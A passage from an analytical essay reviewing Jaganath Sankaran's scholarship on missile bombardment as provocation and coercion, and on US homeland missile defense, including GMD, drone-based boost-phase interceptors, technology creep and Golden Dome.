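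Sankaran argues that an attacker can make people afraid and defenseless by threatening a chemical, biological or nuclear strike, or by showing that it can repeatedly hit their economic and political centers. This fear changes how leaders judge their situation and what they feel driven to do about it, and it makes any existing political weakness more dangerous to them. Under that pressure, they divert substantial forces to stopping the attacks. Sankaran calls this provocation, and it can help the attacker even if nothing else follows. Coercion, the use of threats or limited force to change what an opponent does, occurs only when the diversion fails and the government offers political concessions. Sankaran claims this happens only in some cases.

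Sankaran devotes a chapter to each of five wars. The last column of the table below gives the historical outcome, which the bombardment may or may not have caused.

| War | Bombardment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | German V-1 flying bombs and V-2 missiles against Britain and Belgium | No concessions; Germany surrendered |
| Iran–Iraq War | Missile attacks on each other's cities, the "War of the Cities" | Iran accepted a ceasefire in 1988, after defeats on the ground |
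| Gulf War, 1991 | Iraqi Scuds against Israel and Saudi Arabia | No concessions; Iraq was driven out of Kuwait |
| Second Lebanon War, 2006 | Hezbollah's Katyusha rockets against Israel | Ceasefire after 34 days |
| Yemeni War | Houthi missiles and drones against Saudi Arabia | Truce in 2022, followed by talks |

### The hunt for Saddam's Scuds

The Gulf War shows how far the reaction to missiles can exceed the damage they do. Iraq fired more than 80 modified Scud missiles, according to *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War*, which Steve Fetter wrote with two colleagues. The study says the common belief that missiles with ordinary explosives are tremendously destructive is incorrect, but suggests that this belief may have played a key part in the politics of the war. If each warhead weighed half a ton, 80 would weigh 40 tons, slightly more than one B-52 bomber can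 carry. The explosions killed two people in Israel, and the worst single hit killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia.

Israelis had good reason to be afraid, because Saddam Hussein had threatened to use weapons of mass destruction against Israel if the coalition attacked him. *Deterrence during the Gulf War of 1991* notes that none of the 43 missiles Iraq fired at Israeli cities carried such a warhead. Israelis could not know that beforehand, and families sat in sealed rooms wearing gas masks. Saddam hoped Israel would strike back, because the Arab members of the coalition might then refuse to fight alongside it.

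To keep Israel out of the war, the United States sent it Patriot antimissile batteries and promised to find the launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, commissioned by the US Air Force, counted roughly 1,500 strikes on Scud-related targets among about 42,000 in the air campaign. That is about 3.6 percent of the total, and some 18 strikes for every missile Iraq fired. The percentage understates the effort because it leaves out aircraft that circled over the desert at night waiting for a launch, and the British and American special forces who searched on the ground.

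Aircrews reported destroying dozens of mobile launchers, but the survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* (1992) reported that analysts still disagreed about how well the hunt had worked a year after the war. The survey called it "the most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect" of the air campaign, in a passage quoted in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger secretaryrofdefenserock. The essay also cites *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, in which Kipphut, an Air Force colonel, compares the Scud hunt to the Allied bombing of V-weapon sites. The V-weapon attacks stopped only once ground forces had overrun the launch areas.

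The first steps of Sankaran's argument fit this case well, because a small amount of explosive caused great fear and drew in many aircraft. The rest fits poorly, because Israel did not retaliate, the coalition held together, and Iraq won no concessions. According to his profile on the Asia Policy Program website, Sankaran argues in the book that such diversions damage a war's broader aims, but the coalition defeated Iraq in six weeks. Brookings, which hosted a discussion of the book in November 2024, uses the word "overreaction", but if 3.6 percent of the strikes helped keep Israel out of the war, the effort seems small for what it achieved.

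### Other explanations

Academic reviews of the book are hard to find, although Sankaran presented the work at MIT, Princeton, West Point and elsewhere. The most relevant objections come from an older argument about what bombing can achieve. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape concluded that bombing coerces governments when it convinces them their military plans will fail, and that hurting civilians seldom works. According to War on the Rocks, critics found Pape's categories too mechanistic. An account based on fear could explain what those categories leave out.

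The two explanations conflict most directly over the Iran–Iraq War. In early 1988 Iraq fired well over 100 missiles at Tehran and other cities, and many people fled the capital, partly for fear of chemical warheads. That summer Iran accepted a ceasefire it had long refused, as Sankaran's argument would predict. But Iran had also lost a series of battles since April and clashed with the US Navy in the Persian Gulf, and its economy was exhausted, so Pape's explanation can account for the ceasefire without the missiles.

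Leaders may also divert forces without being afraid themselves. A prime minister may calmly calculate that voters want protection, or a president that an ally needs a visible gesture. The 1991 case looks like an example. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, considered the Scuds militarily unimportant. The pressure to hunt them, mostly with American aircraft, came from officials in Washington who were worried about Israel, where most of the fear was. This doesn't refute Sankaran's argument, which includes political vulnerability, but it leaves less of the diversion to be explained by the emotions of the people who gave the orders. Minutes and diaries from the time could help show whether they acted out of alarm or calculation.

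Another problem is that all five cases are campaigns that drew a strong reaction, which makes it hard to learn when bombardment fails to provoke one. The Afghan government, for instance, fired well over 1,000 Scuds between 1988 and 1992 at rebels who had no capital to defend and few aircraft to divert. If the argument is right, bombardment should work best against governments that answer to frightened city dwellers and have forces they can move.

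Sankaran presents the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as current examples. By the time the book came out, Russia had bombarded Ukrainian cities for more than two years. Ukraine had not given in, but, as Sankaran would expect, it had placed scarce air defenses around its cities even though its troops at the front also needed them.

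## Missile defense: the studies with Steve Fetter and after

Sankaran's best-known work on missile defense, written with Steve Fetter, examines how the United States should protect itself from North Korean ICBMs. *Reexamining Homeland Missile Defense against North Korea* (2020) compares GMD with a defense that fires interceptors from aircraft. Sankaran and Fetter developed this alternative further in *Defending the United States*, published in International Security in the winter of 2021–22. They argued that the United States cannot rely on GMD against North Korea, and that keeping it gives Russia and China a reason to build more weapons.

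### How GMD works, and why decoys defeat it

When they wrote, GMD had 44 interceptors, 40 at Fort Greely in Alaska and four at Vandenberg in California. Once satellites and radars have tracked a launch, crews fire interceptors towards a point on the warhead's predicted path. Each interceptor is a rocket that releases a kill vehicle, a device about 1.4 meters long that steers into the warhead to destroy it.

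The kill vehicle has to pick the right object to hit. According to the American Physical Society's 2025 report, by Lamb and colleagues, the warhead and the objects around it come into the kill vehicle's view only about a minute before impact and remain points of light until the last few seconds. It is easier for an attacker to put the warhead inside a balloon, so that it resembles a cheap decoy, than to make decoys that resemble the warhead. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that an attacker with reasonable time, money and skill could field countermeasures that the defense could not handle at any reasonable extra cost.

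Decoys also use up interceptors. Lamb and colleagues expect crews to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead. At four each, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects, so one missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing balloons could use up all of them.

GMD hit its target in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. No test up to 2021 included complex countermeasures. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. The Pentagon's testing office nevertheless credits GMD with the ability to stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. GMD's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on how good North Korea's decoys are, which outsiders don't know.

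### A hurried deployment

Sankaran and Fetter blamed many of GMD's failures on the George W. Bush administration's rush to deploy it, and gave three causes for the rush.

The first was a seemingly imminent threat from North Korea. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that the country could have an ICBM within five years of deciding to build one. A few weeks later North Korea surprised American intelligence by launching a multistage rocket.

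Domestic politics was the second cause. Republicans had promised a missile defense in their 1994 election manifesto and attacked President Clinton over the issue in 1996. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Democrats were less willing to oppose a president on national security.

The third was what Sankaran and Fetter call technological hubris. Rumsfeld, by then defense secretary, played down failed tests by recalling that the first American spy satellite program had failed 11 times before it worked. Sankaran and Fetter answered with a 1969 passage by Herbert York, a former Pentagon research chief, about people who compared missile defense to the moon landing. Because an enemy, unlike nature, responds to an engineer's progress, York said the comparison would hold only if someone jerked the moon away just before the astronauts landed.

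The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, deployed its first kill vehicle in 2004, three years before its first flight test. It deployed the second model more than five years before that model's first test, and fixing the faults raised the cost from $236 million to almost $2 billion. The agency planned a third model more carefully, but after North Korea's 2017 tests it received orders to speed up the work and cut the number of flight tests. The Pentagon canceled that model in August 2019.

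This is good evidence that haste made the kill vehicles unreliable. How much each of the three causes contributed is less clear, because all were present at once and Sankaran and Fetter did not compare GMD with a program that lacked one of them. They did note that two regional defenses developed under less political pressure had much better test success rates, 81 and 100 percent. But those systems mostly face shorter-range missiles, whose warheads are slower and easier to hit. Haste also does not explain the decoy problem, as Sankaran and Fetter recognized, because a midcourse defense built patiently would have it too.

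### Interceptors on drones

Their alternative was to hit the missile during its boost phase, before it can release decoys. They took the basic design from the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol. Reaper drones with enlarged wings would circle 15 kilometers above the Sea of Japan for up to 24 hours. Each could carry about 1,350 kilograms, enough for two interceptors that would reach 5 kilometers per second. The interceptor exists only as a design, based on existing rocket motors.

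Such a system is politically attractive because its reach is short. Drones over the sea could intercept missiles rising from a small country, but not those launched from deep inside Russia or China.

To test the idea, Sankaran and Fetter simulated launches from three North Korean sites towards American cities. They calculated how far an interceptor could travel horizontally before interception, then drew a circle with that radius around the point on the ground below the interception. An interceptor fired from a drone anywhere inside the circle could reach the missile in time.

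The time limit depends on where the debris would fall. If an interceptor stops the engines early enough, the missile has not reached full speed and its wreckage falls short of the United States. For the Hwasong-15, a liquid-fueled ICBM that North Korea first tested in 2017, the limit is 270 seconds after launch.

| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hypothetical solid-fueled ICBM |
|---|---|---|
| Engines burn for | 299 seconds | 170 seconds |
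| Defense commits an interceptor at | 65 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Latest interception that keeps debris off US territory | 270 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Time left for the interceptor's flight | 205 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Greatest distance at 5 km per second | 1,025 km | 500 km |

The last two rows follow from the others by simple arithmetic. They overstate the interceptor's reach because they leave out the time it needs to accelerate.

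The results against the Hwasong-15 were encouraging. If the missile came from near Wonsan on the east coast, the drones could stay 300 kilometers offshore. The hardest case was a launch towards Boston from near Chunggangup in the northwest, because the missile flies away from the Sea of Japan, but a drone 100 kilometers offshore could still intercept it at about 255 seconds. Lamb and colleagues give the missile a slightly shorter burn of 289 seconds. This changes little, since Sankaran and Fetter had also tried 290 seconds and found only a slight loss of performance in the hardest case.

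Solid fuel burns faster, which halves the interceptor's reach. Chunggangup is about 240 kilometers from the east coast, so a drone 100 kilometers out to sea is at least 340 kilometers from the launch site. An interceptor with a reach of less than 500 kilometers would use most of that distance getting to the launch site, and by then the missile would be high above and heading away. Sankaran and Fetter found that the drones could stop some solid-fueled missiles fired from the east and center of the country, but none fired from the northwest at the eastern United States.

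They proposed several ways to deal with this gap, including accepting later interceptions. If an interceptor hit a solid-fueled missile aimed at Austin, Texas, after 165 seconds, the debris would land about 35 miles from Cody, Wyoming, a town of 10,000 people, instead of in Austin's metropolitan area of 2.2 million. They also suggested that China or Russia might let the drones fly near North Korea's land borders, though they acknowledged that the political barriers looked enormous. They argued that partial coverage could still deter North Korea because its leaders would be unsure how well the defense worked.

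### What the calculation leaves out

Sankaran and Fetter stated that they had calculated whether an interceptor could reach a missile, not how likely it was to hit. Sensors detect the missile's bright flame, but the kill vehicle must strike the much dimmer body in front of it. Sankaran and Fetter left that problem to later work, and Lamb and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated a solution.

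The drones might also not survive. Most North Korean air defense missiles have a range under 50 kilometers, but one type, the SA-5, can reach 150 to 300. The drones would probably be safe 300 kilometers offshore, but in the hardest case they would have to come within 100. Sankaran and Fetter suggested jamming the SA-5's old radars or sending aircraft to suppress the batteries. The second option is hard to reconcile with their 2020 paper, in which they considered whether a defense might push North Korea into firing early for fear of losing its missiles. Attacks on its air defenses would greatly increase that fear, while Sankaran and Fetter had expected drones patrolling outside its airspace to add little to it.

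The system is meant to reassure China, but Lamb and colleagues point out that many interceptions would have to take place hundreds of kilometers inside Chinese airspace, and that spent rocket stages and kill vehicles that missed would fall on China or Russia. The crew would have less than a minute to decide whether to fire, so the United States would have to shoot over Chinese territory almost automatically.

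The solid-fueled missile in Sankaran and Fetter's calculation was hypothetical, but in 2023 North Korea tested a real one, the Hwasong-18, three times. Its estimated burn time is about 170 seconds, the figure they had used. Lamb and colleagues, whose study group included Fetter, conclude that interceptors based on land, at sea or in the air would have "little or no ability" to defend the whole continental United States against it. This is consistent with Sankaran and Fetter's earlier calculation, in which the northwest remained uncovered.

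North Korea will probably keep its liquid-fueled ICBMs. The largest, the Hwasong-17, may burn for about 400 seconds, which would make it an easier target. Drones could still make those missiles less useful. But in a war North Korea would choose which missiles to fire and from where, so the proposal is much weaker than it was in 2021.

### Russian and Chinese objections

The case for replacing GMD also depends on how much the system harms relations with Russia and China. According to the American negotiator Strobe Talbott, Russian officials calculated in the 1990s that American precision weapons might disable 90 percent of their nuclear forces. Even a small defense might then stop much of what was left. The officials also expected that the United States could add interceptors quickly once the radars and control systems were in place. Chinese experts make a similar argument and cite the American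 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as proof that promises of restraint do not last.

In March 2018 President Putin presented new weapons as an answer to American missile defenses. They included a heavy ICBM that could attack from the south, where there are few American radars, and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Sankaran and Fetter judged that such weapons make little sense except as ways to evade missile defenses. They were more cautious in linking China's construction of hundreds of missile silos to American defenses.

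Robert Soofer, a former Pentagon nuclear policy official, disputes this in *‘First, we will defend the homeland’* (2025). He notes that American and Russian nuclear arsenals shrank by two-thirds after the United States left the treaty in 2002. Russia has 68 nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow, more than the United States has in GMD. He cites experienced researchers who attribute the new Russian and Chinese weapons to politics.

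The two-thirds figure is strong evidence that missile defenses do not automatically cause an arms race. It is weaker evidence that they do no harm, because both countries were cutting oversized Cold War arsenals at the time and GMD was small. A government can also reduce its total while spending heavily on weapons that evade interceptors, as Russia did. Russia's behavior over the past two decades is a poor guide to China's, because China started with far fewer missiles.

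Even if Sankaran and Fetter are right about the harm, drones would reduce it only if they replaced GMD or came with a limit on GMD. Russia and China would have the same complaint if the drones were simply added to GMD.

### Technology creep

Sankaran continued the argument alone in *The Delusions and Dangers of Missile Defense* (2023), an article for Arms Control Today. He described American policy as the worst of both worlds because the defenses cannot offer lasting protection from regional missiles, yet together look capable enough to alarm Russia and China. On the first point, he cited two of his earlier papers on missile defense in Asia and the war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia fired Patriot interceptors costing about $1 million each at Houthi drones costing less than $10,000. At that 100-to-one cost ratio, a defender can run out of interceptors first, but a single shot can still be worth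 the money because a drone can do far more than $1 million of damage to an oil plant.

In *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, Sankaran (2025) examined why American missile defenses kept improving in ways that could threaten Russia and China, even though American governments had said for years that the defenses were not aimed at either country. He attributed this to "technology creep", which he defined as the development of more advanced weapons that turn out to be surprisingly powerful, without policymakers first debating the effect on strategic stability. Engineers, project managers and military services each pursue their own interests, and small improvements add up. His historical example is the guidance of American ICBMs. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT spent decades making navigation instruments slightly better, the Air Force paid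 for the work, and by the 1980s the missiles were accurate enough to make Soviet leaders fear a first strike.

He hypothesized that powerful weapons can emerge in this way when decision makers pay too little attention to the consequences, and that officials will use foreign threats to justify the weapons.

His clearest evidence for the first is the Navy's SPY-6 radar. The Navy asked for 30 times the sensitivity of the old radar and got nearly 100 times. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so range grows only with the fourth root of sensitivity. The finished radar therefore has about 3.2 times the range of the old one, instead of the roughly 2.3 times that the requirement implied. Ships can also now fire using data from distant sensors, which the Missile Defense Agency says increases the area they can defend sevenfold.

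The SM-3 IIA, an interceptor those ships carry, is his most important case. Engineers designed it to intercept medium- and intermediate-range missiles. In the 1990s, American and Russian negotiators distinguished regional from homeland defenses partly by agreeing not to test regional interceptors against targets with ranges over 3,500 kilometers. In November 2020, a US ship used an SM-3 IIA to destroy an ICBM-range target. American officials had earlier ridiculed Russian worries that SM-3 interceptors might stop ICBMs. The Navy had 49 ships equipped for missile defense in late 2023 and expected to have 69 by 2030.

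This case also qualifies Sankaran's 2015 study, whose reassuring conclusion depended on American interceptors being based in Poland and Romania, as planned. He still holds that they cannot catch most Russian ICBMs from there, but he now adds that the same interceptors might help defend the United States if ships carried them near its coasts.

But creep, in his sense, explains the radar better than it explains the missile defense program as a whole. The SM-3 IIA is a poor example of it, because Congress ordered the test in response to North Korea's missiles. That fits his second hypothesis, and it means that elected politicians made the decision, even if they gave little thought to Russia and China. Another of his examples is a program to put several kill vehicles on one interceptor. Defense Secretary Robert Gates weighed the consequences and canceled it in 2009 because it suited a Russian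 or Chinese threat, but the Pentagon revived it in 2015.

Sankaran uses the history of American planning to explain why Russia and China have reason to fear American defenses even if GMD barely works. In the 1960s the Pentagon planned against a Soviet defense better than even its high intelligence estimates predicted. It ended up able to destroy half the Soviet population, though its own analysts thought being able to destroy a fifth was enough to deter an attack. Planners who cannot risk being wrong respond to what a defense might become. Sankaran also warns that the 2020 test may have proved less than its supporters say, and Lamb and colleagues note that it took place under highly favorable conditions.

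### The case for a wider defense

Soofer wants the United States to stop treating North Korean missiles differently from Russian and Chinese ones. He does not propose a shield over the whole population. He worries that Russia or China might fire, or threaten to fire, a few missiles to frighten the United States out of a regional war. A defense able to stop about 100 warheads would force them to choose between an attack that might fail and one so large that it would invite full retaliation. He would add ship-based and ground-based interceptors to GMD in layers, for $4–5 billion a year on top of the roughly $3 billion the United States already spends on homeland missile defense.

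His reasoning is close to Sankaran and Fetter's argument for their drones, that an imperfect defense can deter by making the attacker unsure, but they disagree about which countries it should apply to. North Korea would struggle to outbuild the United States, but Russia and China can add warheads. A defense against 100 warheads looks small compared with either country's full arsenal but large compared with what might survive a first strike.

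Soofer also expects that decoys that fool one layer will fail against another. That is plausible for terminal interceptors, but they can protect only small areas. The ship-based SM-3 intercepts in space, so the balloons that fool GMD would fool it too.

### Golden Dome

On January 27, 2025, three weeks after Soofer's study appeared, President Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, now called Golden Dome. The order covers attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" and ended the policy of relying on deterrence alone against Russian and Chinese ICBMs. It went well beyond Soofer's limited defense and called for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in their boost phase. In May 2025 Trump said the system would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that orbiting interceptors able to stop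 just one or two North Korean missiles would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years.

The numbers are large because satellites keep moving, so only a few are over North Korea at any moment. Lamb and colleagues calculated the minimum number of orbiting interceptors for several attacks.

| Attack | One missile | Ten missiles at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 4,000 |
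| Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 16,000 |

Russia and China have hundreds of ICBMs. Boost-phase defense appealed to Sankaran and Fetter because it could cover North Korea without covering Russia and China, but orbiting interceptors would pass over all three countries.

Sankaran's 2025 article came out in May, more than three months after the order, but he does not mention Golden Dome in it. He wrote about a government whose equipment went beyond its stated policy, and recommended defining what a "limited" defense is and extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The treaty expired in February 2026. Golden Dome differs from the case he described because the president changed the policy first and then ordered equipment to match.
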